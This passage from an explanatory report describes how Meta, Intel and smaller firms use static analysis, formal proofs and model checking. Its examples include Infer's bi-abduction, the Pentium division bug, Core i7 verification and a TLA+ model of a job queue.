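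Customer demand was much less visible. Ahman and colleagues call proofs a strong selling point, but the people they had to convince were mainly engineers and open-source developers, not paying customers. Cook has said that customers did not ask for this work at his employers before Amazon, which included Microsoft. A company can therefore succeed with formal methods without extra sales (R in the break-even condition). Those sales may matter more for how long it keeps funding the work. Static Driver Verifier had users and a good record, but Microsoft could replace it in the certification process without losing sales.

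Microsoft's record is only partly independent evidence that other organizations can do what AWS did. Cook worked on Static Driver Verifier before he went to Amazon, and AWS wrote its authorization engine in Dafny, a language developed at Microsoft Research. Other companies can download many of the same tools for free, but they will find it harder to copy the years of support that Microsoft gave its researchers before anyone knew whether the work would be worth the investment.

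## Meta's choice to find bugs at code review without proving their absence

Meta also uses methods that come from program proof, but mainly to find bugs. Its best-known tool, Infer, came from a start-up that the company, then named Facebook, bought in 2013. Facebook released it as open source two years later. *Scaling Static Analyses at Facebook* (Distefano et al., 2019) states that the company's developers have fixed more than 100,000 problems that Infer reported. However, code may still contain errors of the kinds Infer looks for even when it reports none.

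### How Infer analyses a small function

One common error that Infer looks for is a null dereference. A pointer is a variable that holds a memory address. If it holds the special value null, there is no memory at that address, and a program that tries to use it usually crashes. This C code can crash in that way:

```
1  void set(int *p) {
2      *p = 10;
3  }
4
5  void make(int *r) {
6      int *q = malloc(sizeof(int));
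7      set(q);
8      *r = 0;
9      free(q);
10 }
```

Line 6 reserves memory and stores its address in q, but if no memory is available, q becomes null. Line 7 passes q to `set` without checking for null, and line 2 then tries to write to it.

Infer describes memory in separation logic. The formula q ↦ 10 means that q holds the address of a memory cell containing 10, and q ↦ – means that the cell could contain anything. The symbol * means "and separately", so q ↦ 10 * r ↦ 0 describes two different cells. Writing to one cell cannot change the other, so Infer can analyse each instruction by considering only the memory that the instruction accesses.

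For each instruction, Infer solves for two unknowns at once, a technique called bi-abduction:

memory available * **missing** ⊢ memory needed * **left over**

The sign ⊢ means that the left side implies the right. The missing part is memory that the function's caller must supply, and the leftover part is memory that the instruction does not touch. In `set`, no memory is available at first and line 2 needs a cell at p, so the missing part is p ↦ –. Infer works out the specification without anyone having to write it, and stores it as a summary: `set` needs p ↦ – and leaves p ↦ 10.

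Infer then uses the summary to analyse `make`. If line 6 succeeds, the analysis goes as follows:

| Line | Available | Needed | Missing | Left over | Memory afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | q ↦ – |
| 7 | q ↦ – | q ↦ – | Nothing | Nothing | q ↦ 10 |
| 8 | q ↦ 10 | r ↦ – | r ↦ – | q ↦ 10 | q ↦ 10 * r ↦ 0 |
| 9 | q ↦ 10 * r ↦ 0 | q ↦ – | Nothing | r ↦ 0 | r ↦ 0 |

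On this path, `make` requires r ↦ – from its caller and leaves r ↦ 0. If line 6 fails, q is null when the program reaches line 7. The summary of `set` requires a cell at q, but null is never the address of a cell, and no caller can supply one because `make` creates q itself. The proof therefore fails, and Infer reports a possible null dereference and the path that leads to it.

Loops need an extra step. Suppose a function frees a linked list, a chain of cells that each hold the address of the next. One pass through the loop needs one cell, two passes need two, and so on, so the analysis would never end. The method therefore replaces a chain of two cells with "a list of any length". Calcagno, Distefano and colleagues defend this guess in *Compositional Shape Analysis by means of Bi-Abduction*, arguing that a program that handles lists of two or three cells safely will seldom fail on four or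 five. Because the guess can still be wrong, a second analysis checks it.

Summaries are also what make the method fast. If a programmer edits `make`, Infer can reuse the stored summary of `set`. If the programmer edits `set`, Infer has to reconsider only `set` and the functions that depend on it. Earlier analyses of this kind had handled programs of at most about 10,000 lines, and researchers first had to spend days or weeks studying each program and writing down what it needed. Calcagno and colleagues ran their prototype on more than three million lines without such preparation, though it could prove nothing about some of the functions. (Microsoft's SLAM also needed a hand-written model of the code around each driver.)

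### The same analysis, overnight and at code review

At first, Facebook ran Infer once a night on its entire Android codebase. The Infer team assigned 20 to 30 of the reported problems to the developers who seemed best placed to fix them. Developers acted on almost none of the reports, even though the team believed that fewer than 20% were false alarms.

The team then set Infer to run whenever a programmer submitted a change for review and to post its warnings as comments on the new code. The fix rate rose to over 70%, although the analysis and its rate of false alarms had not changed. Developers explained that a warning about old code interrupts their work, whereas during a review they are already thinking about the code. A warning at review also goes to the person who just wrote the code, while it can be hard to find the right person to fix an old problem because its author may have left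 the company.

This was not a controlled experiment. The nightly list covered the whole codebase, while the review comments normally cover only problems that the change introduces. Old bugs in a working app may have done little visible harm, which could have given developers better reasons to ignore the nightly list. The difference is too large to be due to chance alone, but the timing of the warnings may not explain all of it.

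Infer's comments have to arrive during the code review. Infer takes about 15 minutes on average to process a change, but it can take more than an hour to analyse a whole app. Simpler tools that check one function at a time would be faster but would miss many bugs. More than half of the fixes for null dereferences, data races and security problems that Meta examined in 2017 involved several functions. One bug that Infer found in OpenSSL had a path of 61 steps.

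### RacerD and Zoncolan

A data race occurs when two parts of a program use the same memory at the same time and at least one of them writes to it. In early 2016, Facebook researchers began work on RacerD, an addition to Infer meant to prove programs free of data races. Ten months later, the engineers responsible for News Feed on Android asked for help. They were about to convert hundreds of single-threaded classes to run in parallel and could not wait another year for a finished proof tool.

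The researchers gave up on proving that no races exist and quickly built RacerD, a tool that reported likely ones. Developers fixed more than 2,500 of the races it found in the year to March 2018, about half of those it reported. In that year the company observed only three Android data races that RacerD had missed, all because of errors in the tool itself. An Android engineer said that the conversion would not have been tenable without Infer.

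Zoncolan looks for security and privacy faults in the more than 100 million lines of code behind the Facebook website. It traces data from inputs an attacker controls to places where that data could do harm. In one example from Distefano and colleagues, a page builds the address of a form from a group member's ID. An attacker who supplies "../../users/delete_user/" as the ID can redirect the form, so that anyone who submits it deletes their own account. Zoncolan finds such paths even when they pass through many functions, and it analyses the whole codebase in less than 30 minutes on a 24-core server.

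The company accepts more false alarms from Zoncolan than from Infer because a missed security fault can be very harmful. Security engineers see all of Zoncolan's warnings, while ordinary developers automatically receive only the most reliable kinds. In one six-month period, Zoncolan prevented 211 severe faults at code review and found another 122 in existing code. It detected 43.3% of the severe security bugs known to the company, more than either manual security reviews or outside researchers who were rewarded for reporting bugs.

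### What Meta gave up

A sound tool has to report every place where it cannot rule out the kind of error it looks for. In code that has no specification and that thousands of programmers change every day, this could produce so many false alarms that developers would soon ignore them. Meta's tools therefore leave some doubtful cases unreported and miss some real bugs as a result.

A manager can learn only a limited amount from Infer's reports. Suppose Infer reports 100 problems and developers fix 70. The manager knows that the developers thought 70 reports were worth acting on. But some of those 70 may have been harmless, because Distefano and colleagues count any change that removes the warning as an action. The manager also can't tell whether the code contains ten more bugs or 10,000. Even if Infer found every null dereference, the app could still have other kinds of bugs, such as showing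 a private photo to the wrong person.

Meta uses crashes, security reviews and reports by outsiders to estimate what its tools miss. By 2019 it had found about 11 faults that Zoncolan should have caught but missed. The low number is encouraging, but it includes only faults that somebody noticed. A company with a few thousand users would probably notice fewer missed bugs than Meta because fewer people run its code. Meta's scale therefore helps it judge its tools, much as AWS's traffic helped AWS test the specification of its authorization engine.

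### A logic for finding bugs

The theory behind Infer, separation logic, did not fit the way Meta used the tool. Separation logic can prove that certain errors are absent, but a failed proof does not establish that an error exists. *Finding Real Bugs in Big Programs with Incorrectness Logic* (Le, Raad and colleagues, 2022) explains that Infer used rules of thumb to decide which failed proofs to report. Engineers had improved these rules using developers' feedback, but had no theory of why the rules worked.

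In 2020 Peter O'Hearn, one of the researchers behind Infer, published such a theory, called incorrectness logic. Bruni and Gori (2024), in *Program analysis*, set out the difference between it and ordinary program proof. Let R be the set of results a program can actually produce, and Q the set that the analysis describes:

- To prove correctness, R must lie inside Q. The description covers every real result but may include impossible ones.
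- To prove that a bug exists, Q must lie inside R. Every result in the description can really happen, but the description may leave some out.

Suppose a program sets y = 2 * x, where x can be any whole number. A correctness proof can use the description "y is a whole number". But if the program would crash if y were 3, an analysis that uses only this description will raise a false alarm, because y is always even. Incorrectness logic can use the description "y is 2, 4 or 6". If the program crashes when y is 4, the bug is certainly real, though the analysis would miss a crash at 8.

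An analysis of the second kind can therefore skip parts of a program to save time without creating false alarms. *Underapproximate Reasoning at Scale*, a talk by O'Hearn, reports that Pulse, a newer analysis within Infer, ran 2.75 times faster when it tracked at most 20 possibilities at once instead of 50, and still found 97% of the problems.

Some real errors are still not worth reporting. In the earlier example, `set` crashes if a caller passes it null, but its author may have assumed that no caller would. Le and colleagues call this a latent error. The error in `make` is manifest, because it can happen whatever the caller does. Their tool, Pulse-X, reports only manifest errors, with a few exceptions such as memory leaks. They proved that, under their assumptions, every manifest error in a function happens in some real run if the program uses that function. In practice, the tool raised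 false alarms when it lacked information about other code.

Pulse-X found 15 new bugs in OpenSSL, and the maintainers confirmed and fixed all of them. Their confirmation is useful evidence because it comes from outside Meta, whose employees supplied most of the other figures. One maintainer initially called a report a false alarm, because the function that reserved the memory would stop the program instead of returning null. The maintainer accepted that the bug was real after the path in the report showed that the code could use another function with the same name, which did return null.

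Meta added a slightly looser version of the rule for manifest errors to Pulse. This reduced false alarms enough for the company to turn on Pulse's null checks for codebases with millions of lines. Developers fixed over 80% of the reported problems, though by 2022 that was only tens of bugs.

### Tests written by language models

Meta has since turned to language models to write tests, which involves no proof. With its Automated Compliance Hardener (ACH), an engineer describes a kind of fault in ordinary words, for example one that would expose private data. A language model inserts such a fault into a copy of the code and then writes a test that passes on the original but fails on the copy. If a programmer later makes a similar mistake, the test should catch it. According to Meta (2025), ACH still generates tests if the description is incomplete or contradicts itself.

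Meta tried ACH, its LLM-based test generator, on 10,795 classes of Android code from October to December 2024, according to *Mutation Guided LLM based Test Generation at Meta* (2025). ZenML's *LLM-Powered Mutation Testing for Automated Compliance at Scale* (2025) reports that privacy engineers accepted 73% of the tests but judged only 36% relevant to privacy. The engineers found many of the tests worth keeping, but these figures don't measure how many real privacy faults the tests will prevent.

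ACH's tests guard against future mistakes. Becker, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Just-in-Time Catching Test Generation at Meta*, describe tests that look for mistakes in a change under review. Every night the system selects the previous day's riskiest changes and takes these steps:

1. A language model infers what the programmer was trying to do from the code and the title and summary of the change.
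2. It lists ways in which such a change could go wrong.
3. It plants each of these faults in the old version of the code.
4. It writes tests that pass on the old version and fail on the versions with planted faults.
5. The system runs these tests on the programmer's actual change.

If a test fails in step 5, the change has altered some behaviour that the test checks. In the trial, 52 of 811 tests failed, covering 49 of 617 changes (7.9%). A simpler method, which treated the whole change as a fault and ignored its purpose, produced failing tests for 4% of changes.

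Most of these failures are not bugs, because programmers usually change behaviour on purpose. Language models and fixed rules therefore rank the failures, and this reduced human reviewers' work by about 70%. Between mid-September and the end of October 2025, the reviewers contacted 41 engineers about suspicious results. Eight of these results were real bugs, and four of those would have caused serious failures.

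Four out of five messages were therefore false alarms, a far higher share than the Infer team estimated for its tool. Engineers apparently tolerated this because they did not have to read the test. They received a description of what had changed, such as an expression that used to be true and was now false, and were asked whether they had intended the change. They could dismiss a false alarm within a few minutes. Eight bugs are too few to establish a reliable success rate, and the trial did not measure how many serious bugs the system missed.

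The method has no specification to check new code against, so it treats the old version as a provisional specification. AWS did something similar when it replaced its authorization engine, but the new engine was supposed to behave exactly like the old one. At Meta, the behaviour is often supposed to change, so only a person can decide whether a difference is a mistake.

### Different conditions, different methods

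The record does not show that Meta tried full proofs on components similar to AWS's and found them not worth the effort, which would make it a counterexample. The closest case is RacerD, where the researchers gave up on proof because a product team needed help within months. Meta's choice also does not mean that a proof would be a poor use of effort for a small, stable component such as an encryption routine.

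For most of Meta's code, though, the break-even condition looks much less favorable than for the components AWS verified. Each of Meta's main codebases receives thousands of changes a day, so keeping a full proof up to date could take an enormous amount of work. Extra sales are also unlikely to help pay for that work, because most people use Facebook for free and never see a proof or a bug report, whereas AWS's customers ask about the security of the machines they rent. Infer and Zoncolan don't need a specification for each product because they check for behavior that would be an error in almost any program. Meta can then spread the cost of developing them over many millions of lines of code.

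Some failures at Meta do more harm than others. Meta can repair its website several times a day, and immediately if necessary, so an ordinary crash there may do little lasting damage. Its apps are harder to repair because, when Distefano and colleagues wrote, the company released new versions weekly and some people did not install them. A privacy leak may be impossible to undo. Huisman and colleagues name the huge economic cost of failures as Facebook's reason for using Infer. Meta therefore has good reason to prevent bugs, but for many kinds of bug it can accept a method that misses some.

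Amazon combines the two approaches. It uses Infer, and AWS reruns its s2n proofs whenever the code changes, so its engineers get quick feedback much as Meta's do. A company with a large product, frequent changes and no specification can learn more from Meta than from the Nitro proof. Infer is free, but the company should show its warnings during code review and keep testing the product. Meta also had enough important code to justify its own teams of analysis experts, which a smaller company may not be able to afford.

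## Intel's processor verification after the Pentium division bug

In 1994 Intel had to replace physical chips because five entries in a small table were wrong, which cost it $475 million. Meta, by contrast, can correct a mistake on its website within hours. Intel has used formal verification on its arithmetic circuits since the bug. At first this supplemented ordinary testing, but it later replaced most of the testing for one large part of a processor. Intel's program is about 15 years older than AWS's, and it began because of a costly failure rather than demand from security-minded customers.

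### How the Pentium divided

The Pentium, released in 1993, used a division method called SRT, which works like long division in base 4 but allows the quotient digits −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2. If one digit is slightly too high, a negative digit can correct it in the next step.

Let r be the amount still to be divided, measured in multiples of the divisor. In each step the chip picks a digit q that differs from r by at most 2/3, and the next r is 4 × (r − q). *The Mathematics of the Pentium Division Bug* (Edelman, 1997) gives the example of 1.875 divided by 1. The chip first picks 2, which leaves r = 4 × (1.875 − 2) = −0.5. It then picks −1, which leaves r = 2, and finally 2, which leaves r = 0. The digits 2, −1, 2 stand for 2 − 1/4 + 2/16, which is 1.875.

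If every digit satisfies the 2/3 rule, r stays between −8/3 and 8/3, and every number in that range has a suitable digit. If one digit breaks the rule, r leaves the range and no later digit can correct the answer.

Since a digit only has to be close, the chip can look it up in a table, using the first few bits of the remainder and the divisor. According to *Intel's $475 million error* (2024), which reconstructs this table from the chip under a microscope, the table had 2,048 entries. Many stood for combinations that never occur, and Intel filled these with 0. Five entries at the edge of this unused area stood for combinations that can occur. They should have contained 2, but they also contained 0.

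### One wrong division, step by step

The best-known failure is 4195835 / 3145727. Tim Coe, an engineer who had designed similar circuits, predicted it from his own model of the chip. He did not own a Pentium, so he borrowed a demonstration machine from a local computer store to check, according to *A Tale of Two Numbers*.

The chip first shifts both numbers into the range from 1 to 2. In this case that halves the ratio, so r starts at 0.66691 and the chip doubles the result at the end.

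| Step | r | Correct digit | Pentium's digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.66691 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | −1.33236 | −1 | −1 |
| 3 | −1.32944 | −1 | −1 |
| 4 | −1.31775 | −1 | −1 |
| 5 | −1.27098 | −1 | −1 |
| 6 | −1.08393 | −1 | −1 |
| 7 | −0.33572 | −1 or 0 | −1 |
| 8 | 2.65712 | 2 | 2 |
| 9 | 2.62848 | 2 | 0 |

In step 9 the chip reads one of the five bad entries. The next r should be 4 × (2.62848 − 2), or about 2.5, but it becomes 4 × 2.62848, or about 10.5, far outside the permitted range. The Pentium returns 1.33373906 instead of 1.33382044. Multiplying the wrong answer by 3145727 gives about 4195579, which is 256 too low.

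### Why tests missed the bad entries

About one random division in 9 billion goes wrong, even though five of the table's 2,048 entries are bad. Edelman shows that a division can reach a bad entry only from the entry just below it, as in steps 8 and 9, and never before the ninth step. The divisor must also begin with one of five bit patterns and have 1s in its fifth through tenth binary places. Only about one divisor in 200 meets these conditions, and only certain dividends then produce an error.

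Pratt (1995), in *Anatomy of the Pentium Bug*, calculates that a Pentium doing nothing but random divisions would make an error about every 75 minutes. Before manufacture, engineers can test only a simulated chip, which is far slower. Kaivola, Ghughal and colleagues (2009), in *Replacing Testing with Formal Verification in Intel Core i7 Processor Execution Engine*, report that a simulation of the entire Core i7, a later processor, ran at two to three cycles per second. At that speed, one computer would need more than 3,000 years to simulate 9 billion divisions of 34 cycles each.

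Tests aimed at particular parts of the table might not have helped either. Pratt points out that engineers who believe an entry is unreachable will not write a test for it.

The cause of the error is still in dispute. Intel blamed a script that left out entries when it copied the table into the chip. *Intel's $475 million error* argues that someone misplaced a whole boundary of the table, because the pattern of the 16 missing entries, 11 of which have no effect, fits a mathematical mistake. Robert Colwell, who designed a later Intel processor, wrote that engineers had shrunk the table because of a faulty proof and that testers had trusted the engineers. The article questions his account because it assumes that the Pentium's table was based on one in an earlier chip, which had no such table. Pratt nevertheless draws the lesson that proofs checked by hand can be worse than none, because they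 make people less inclined to ask for a machine-checked one.

A formal check of the table might have found the fault. The computer scientist Randal Bryant devised an automatic check for such tables soon afterward, but Edelman was not sure it would have worked directly on the Pentium's. A simpler design would also have avoided the problem. Intel eventually fixed the fault by filling all the unused entries with 2, which made the circuit that stores the table about a third smaller.

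### Why a rare error cost $475 million

Intel's testers found the fault in May 1994. The company considered it trivial and quietly corrected later chips. In October Thomas Nicely, a mathematics professor, noticed wrong results in his research on prime numbers and made the problem public. Intel then offered replacements only to customers who could convince it that they needed accurate division, which caused an uproar. In December IBM stopped shipping computers with the chip, and a week later Intel agreed to replace every faulty Pentium. Intel's 1994 annual report lists the $475 million as a pretax charge for replacing and writing off the processors.

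Intel estimated that a typical user would meet the error once in 27,000 years, while IBM estimated once in 24 days for a person who did 15 minutes of calculations a day. Most of the gap comes from the companies' assumptions about how often people divide. Intel's figure implies about 900 divisions a day and IBM's 4.2 million. IBM also assumed numbers that were about 90 times as likely as random ones to cause an error. Such a difference is possible because the error rate depends heavily on the data. When Pratt took whole numbers below 100, subtracted a millionth from each and divided them by one another, about one division in 400 had an error of at least one part in a million. But IBM sold a competing processor, and *Intel's $475 million error* finds IBM's choice of numbers contrived.

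Apparently only Nicely ever noticed the bug in real work, so the loss L in the break-even condition came almost entirely from customers' reaction, which Intel's replacement policy had made worse. The error was also easy to demonstrate, because anyone with a faulty chip could type in Coe's division, which Nicely (2011) recommends as a test, and get the same wrong answer every time.

### Proving division correct in HOL Light

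According to McLellan's *Formally Verifying Processor Security* (2019), Intel began proving properties of the Pentium's arithmetic unit in 1996. It also used proofs for the Itanium, which left division to software. The chip supplied only a rough value for the reciprocal of the divisor, and a short program improved it. In *Formal verification of IA-64 division algorithms*, Harrison describes how he verified these programs at Intel with HOL Light, the proof assistant that AWS later used for its RSA code.

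Each round of improvement takes two operations. If y is the current estimate of 1/b, the program calculates e = 1 − b × y and replaces y with y + e × y. For b = 3 and a first estimate of 0.3, e is 0.1 and the new estimate is 0.33. The next round gives 0.3333. The relative error falls from 10% to 1% to 0.01%, because each round squares it.

The last digit is much harder because the international standard for floating-point arithmetic, IEEE 754, requires the result to equal the exact answer after rounding. If a machine kept two digits, an exact answer of 1.4499 would round to 1.4, but a very close estimate of 1.4501 would round to 1.5. A proof must therefore show that the estimate and the exact answer never lie on opposite sides of a midpoint such as 1.45.

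Harrison's proof uses the fact that if a and b have p binary digits each, then a/b either equals a given midpoint or differs from it by at least 1/2^(2p+2) of its own size. For single-precision numbers p is 24, so the smallest possible gap is 1/2^50. In one of Intel's programs the error before the final rounding is at most 1/2^52, which is too small to carry the result across a midpoint. This argument covers every pair of numbers at once, apart from exact cases, which Harrison treats separately.

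The work also made division faster. An established theorem required a perfectly rounded value of 1/b before the last steps. While formalizing it, Harrison noticed that its proof needed only a slightly weaker condition. For one program, this condition might have failed for 165 divisors, so he had HOL Light check each of them. For another, the weaker condition justified a version with eight stages instead of nine. AWS's RSA work offered a similar benefit, but Intel's speedup came from the proof itself, so it is easier to credit to formal methods.

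The proofs assume that the processor carries out each instruction correctly and that nobody makes a mistake when copying the programs into a compiler. Intel therefore also kept extensive test suites.

### Running a circuit on symbols

Intel checks the circuits themselves mainly with symbolic trajectory evaluation. *Formal Verification Methods 2* (Harrison, 2003) explains the method with a seven-input AND gate, which should output 1 only if all its inputs are 1. An ordinary simulation would need 2⁷ = 128 runs to try every combination of inputs.

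One way to reduce the number of runs is to feed in symbols instead of numbers. With the inputs a0 to a6, a single run produces the formula "a0 and a1 and … and a6", which the computer compares with the specification. But in a large circuit such formulas can become too big to handle.

Another way is to add a value X, meaning "0 or 1, unknown". If one input is 0, the output is 0 whatever the other six are, so seven runs, each with one 0 and six Xs, cover every case except the one where all inputs are 1, which an eighth run covers.

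Symbolic trajectory evaluation combines the two. Three symbols p, q and r have eight possible combinations, one for each of the eight runs:

| p, q, r | Inputs | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | 0 X X X X X X | 0 |
| 0, 0, 1 | X 0 X X X X X | 0 |
| … | … | 0 |
| 1, 1, 0 | X X X X X X 0 | 0 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1 1 1 1 1 1 1 | 1 |

The simulator runs all eight cases at once and outputs "p and q and r", a formula with three symbols instead of seven. For circuits that take several clock ticks, the specification has the form "if P holds now, Q will hold after n ticks".

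Using X can also lose information. If a signal and its opposite both enter an AND gate, the output is always 0, but a simulator that has X for the signal also computes X for the output. To get 0, the engineer has to use a symbol for the signal instead. Because of this loss, the method can fail to prove something true, but it will not pass a circuit that breaks its specification.

Some operations are still too complex to verify in one run. Formulas for multiplication grow especially fast, so engineers split multiplication and division into stages. Intel's Forte system combines symbolic trajectory evaluation with a theorem prover that helps divide such problems into manageable parts, as Seger, Jones and colleagues describe in *An Industrially Effective Environment for Formal Hardware Verification*. They add that most of the bugs engineers find during this process are in the specification or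 other parts of the verification work, not in the circuit.

### Replacing tests on the Core i7

For years Intel ran formal verification on top of full testing, and Kaivola and colleagues explain why this looked like a poor investment. Good tests find most of the bugs and get the credit, and only a very thorough proof will find the few that remain. Combining the two methods also saves little effort. Test engineers list the situations they consider interesting and run random inputs until nearly all of them have occurred, hoping to find problems they didn't list. They still have to do this when a proof already covers some of the listed situations.

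Intel dropped coverage-driven testing entirely for the Core i7's execution cluster, which does the calculations for more than 2,700 kinds of internal operation. Engineers still used simulation for early checks, some stress tests and areas where the proofs were late. They reran some of the proofs every night and all of them every week because the design kept changing.

Five to eight people worked on the proofs at any time, for a total of about 20 person-years. The team was roughly the size of a normal testing team for such a cluster, or slightly larger. Dodds's advice to leave proof until after testing assumes that a company pays for the tests anyway. If a proof replaces tests, the company can subtract the cost of those tests from P, which on these figures would leave little. But the 20 person-years do not include the decade of earlier projects that had given the team its methods and much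 of its code, so a company starting from nothing would pay far more.

Kaivola and colleagues do not say how many bugs the proofs found, but they list the five that the proofs missed:

| Fault | Where Intel found it | Why the proofs missed it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong signal when the chip stored negative infinity | First manufactured chips | The specification left this case open |
| Loss of a setting that two threads sent at the same moment | First manufactured chips | Engineers had not yet verified this part |
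| Wrong type of error message for certain memory loads | First manufactured chips | The cluster followed an agreed protocol, but the protocol was wrong |
| False warning about lost precision | Whole-chip simulation | The design and the specification had both inherited the same outdated material |
| Damage to the result of a comparison after certain reads | Whole-chip simulation | Engineers had not yet verified this part |

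Three of the five came from a wrong specification and two from unfinished work. Similarly, all the mismatches that production traffic exposed in AWS's authorization engine came from its specification.

The formally verified cluster of the Core i7 had fewer bugs that survived into manufactured chips than any other cluster. This is closer to a controlled comparison than anything AWS has published, because the other clusters were on the same chip and went through conventional testing. The comparison is still imperfect because the clusters do different jobs, arithmetic is unusually easy to specify, and the people reporting the result had done the proofs.

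Kama (2021) writes in *Hardware Security Leak Detection by Symbolic Simulation* that comprehensive formal verification of these execution engines had been standard in virtually all Core processor projects for two decades.

### What favors hardware over cloud software

Processor designers start with unusually good specifications. IEEE 754 defines the result of a division down to the last bit, and Intel's manuals describe every instruction that programmers can use. But when Dasgupta, Park and colleagues (2019) wrote a formal description of 3,155 instruction variants for this family of processors, their tests found errors in the reference manual. The Core i7 team also found that many internal operations had no precise documentation. Where the manual left a result undefined, the chip often still had to behave like older chips, a problem much like the one AWS faced with its old authorization engine.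 The multiplication routines in AWS's RSA code, however, are as easy to specify as any circuit. Good specifications are therefore an advantage of arithmetic and other settled interfaces, whether in hardware or software.

The two industries differ more clearly in how quickly they can repair faults. AWS installed corrected DynamoDB software in every region within nine days of the October 2025 outage. An Intel design usually needs another nine to 12 months of work after it first goes to the factory, and customers may then keep the chip for years. The difference has narrowed, though. The Pentium's microcode, the built-in program that controls complex instructions, could not be changed after manufacture. Since the Pentium Pro of 1995, computers have been able to load small microcode corrections each time they start. Cloud companies also cannot repair some of the damage their faults cause, such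 as lost or leaked data.

Chip makers and cloud providers both spread the cost of one proof over a vast number of uses, but scale makes a failure more expensive for a chip maker. Intel had to replace faulty Pentiums one by one, while a cloud provider can correct a shared service once for everybody. Scale also helps a cloud provider test new software. AWS compared its new authorization engine with the old one on 10¹⁵ real requests before relying on it. By contrast, all the simulation of a processor like the Core i7 on a large server farm before manufacture covers no more than a few minutes of one finished chip's operation. A proof therefore adds more to testing at Intel than at a company that can try new software on live traffic.

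These conditions explain why formal verification could become routine at Intel without extra sales to pay for it. They also make Intel's experience a poor guide for a company whose product has no written standard and whose mistakes take an afternoon to fix.

### Whole chips and timing leaks

Even Intel does not prove a whole processor correct. The execution cluster is one of four main parts of a core, each described by a few hundred thousand lines of code. The Core i7 engineers checked the complete chip by simulating it and comparing the results with a model of the instruction set. Their proofs relied on assumptions about the rest of the chip, and they turned each assumption into an automatic check that ran during these simulations. This exposed many wrong assumptions. Like AWS's comparison of logs with a specification, these checks cover only what happens in the runs. Manufactured chips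 still need testing because electrical effects can make a circuit behave differently from its logical description.

A group of attacks called Spectre exposed a different kind of gap. Modern processors save time by guessing which instructions will come next and starting them early, then discarding the results if the guess was wrong. Suppose a program checks that a position lies inside a list before reading the entry there. An attacker supplies a position outside the list, and the processor guesses that the check will succeed. It reads a secret number from that position and uses it to choose which entry to read from a second table. When the check fails, the processor discards both values, but a copy of the table entry stays in its cache, a small, fast memory. The attacker can then time a read of each table entry, and the fastest one reveals the secret.

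Every instruction in this example gives the correct result, so a proof that results match the manual would succeed. The manual specifies what a program calculates, not how long each step takes. McLellan writes that the weakness had been present in every modern processor, not only Intel's, for 20 years. The confidentiality property that AWS proved for the Nitro Isolation Engine could rule out such a leak only if the outside observer in the model can measure time.

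Engineers can specify some of these leaks once they know about them. After Spectre, Intel's verification team used its existing symbolic simulation to search the execution cluster for places where data could escape. Bar Kama and Kaivola (2021) report that the team found previously unknown potential leaks, which two decades of proofs about correct results had not revealed.

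## Formal specification at companies smaller than AWS

Intel's proofs for one part of the Core i7 took about 20 person-years, more labor than many software companies could put into a whole product. Modeling a design takes much less work, and small teams mostly use formal methods this way. They choose one protocol that is hard to test and whose failure would have serious consequences, describe it in TLA+ or a similar language, write down two or three properties and run a model checker. This checks only the design, so some teams have also looked for manageable ways to compare the design with the code.

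### Two workers and one job

Suppose a web company keeps a list of jobs in a database, and several programs, called workers, look for free jobs and carry them out. An engineer could describe the two steps by which worker w takes a job like this:

```
Look(w)  ==  /\ job = "free"
             /\ state[w] = "ready"
             /\ state' = [state EXCEPT ![w] = "claiming"]
             /\ job' = job

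Claim(w) ==  /\ state[w] = "claiming"
             /\ state' = [state EXCEPT ![w] = "working"]
             /\ job' = "taken"
```

`/\` means "and", and a prime marks a variable's value after the step. `Look` can happen only if the job is free and the worker is ready, and it changes only that worker's state. The first property is that two workers never work on the same job.

With two workers, the model can reach nine states, and in one of them both workers have the job. The checker prints a shortest route to it:

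1. Worker A sees that the job is free.
2. Worker B sees that the job is free.
3. A claims the job.
4. B claims the job.

(The software behind the 2025 DynamoDB outage also acted on a check that had gone out of date.)

The team can fix this by combining the two steps into one that nothing can interrupt. The model then has three states and satisfies the property. A second property is that the job eventually gets done as long as one worker keeps running. To check it, the engineer adds steps in which a worker finishes or crashes, which brings the model to six states. The checker finds a failure after two steps, in which A claims the job and then crashes. The job stays marked as taken, so B never starts it.

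An obvious remedy is a time limit, after which the job becomes free again. But the database cannot distinguish a crashed worker from a slow one, so the first property now fails in three steps. A claims the job, the time limit expires while A is still working, and B claims it too. The team has to decide whether a job may run twice, which is harmless when resizing a photo but not when charging a customer's card. A team that had only written "each job runs once" in a design document might not have noticed the problem.

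In the first model, each extra worker triples the number of states, so ten workers give 59,049 states and 20 give about 3.5 billion. Engineers therefore usually check the model with only two or three workers. The number of possible event orders also grows quickly. In *Why Don't People Use Formal Methods?*, Hillel Wayne calculates that three independent processes with four steps each can run in 34,650 different orders.

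Sometimes writing a specification is enough to reveal a bug. In *Using Formal Methods at Work*, Wayne recalls spending a couple of days on a kill switch that did not stop a system's jobs. As soon as he wrote a specification, he saw that the switch kept new jobs out of the queue but did not stop the processing of those already in it. In other cases the checker finds a bug that nobody would have seen. *Using TLA⁺ at Work* (Helwer, 2023) describes a system for coordinating database snapshots at Microsoft, which Andrew Helwer modelled in 2017. The checker found a bug that took 12 steps to trigger, which he had introduced himself while attempting an optimization.

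### Checking recorded runs at MongoDB

A correct model of the job queue would not reveal that a programmer had left the two steps separate in the code. *eXtreme Modelling in Practice* (Davis, Hirschhorn and Schvimer, 2020) describes two ways that three engineers at MongoDB, a database company, tried to detect differences between a model and the code. One worked and the other failed, and published accounts that include both outcomes are rare in formal methods.

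The first method recorded what the database server did and checked whether a specification allowed it. MongoDB keeps copies of the data on several machines, one of which is the leader. An existing TLA+ specification described how the machines determine which writes a majority of them have copied. The engineers changed the server so that each machine logged its role, its election term, its newest majority-copied write and its list of operations whenever one of these changed. A script merged the logs from three machines into one sequence, and the model checker searched it for steps the specification did not allow.

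Just recording these values consistently took about a month. Each machine runs many threads, which must take locks in a fixed order to avoid blocking one another forever. The logging code sometimes needed a lock that came earlier in this order than one the thread already held. If the thread released its lock and started again, another machine might see the change before the log recorded it.

The specification was also much simpler than the product. For instance, it allowed only one leader at a time, while the real protocol briefly permits two. In one randomized test, the checker found a real fault that the engineers already knew about. The server counted copies on machines that were still joining the group and had not yet stored them durably. But the checker found this four steps into a sequence of about 2,700 and did not check the rest. The engineers changed or added 252 of the specification's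 345 lines to bring it closer to the code. This raised the number of states from 42,034 to 371,368 and the checking time from two seconds to 14 minutes.

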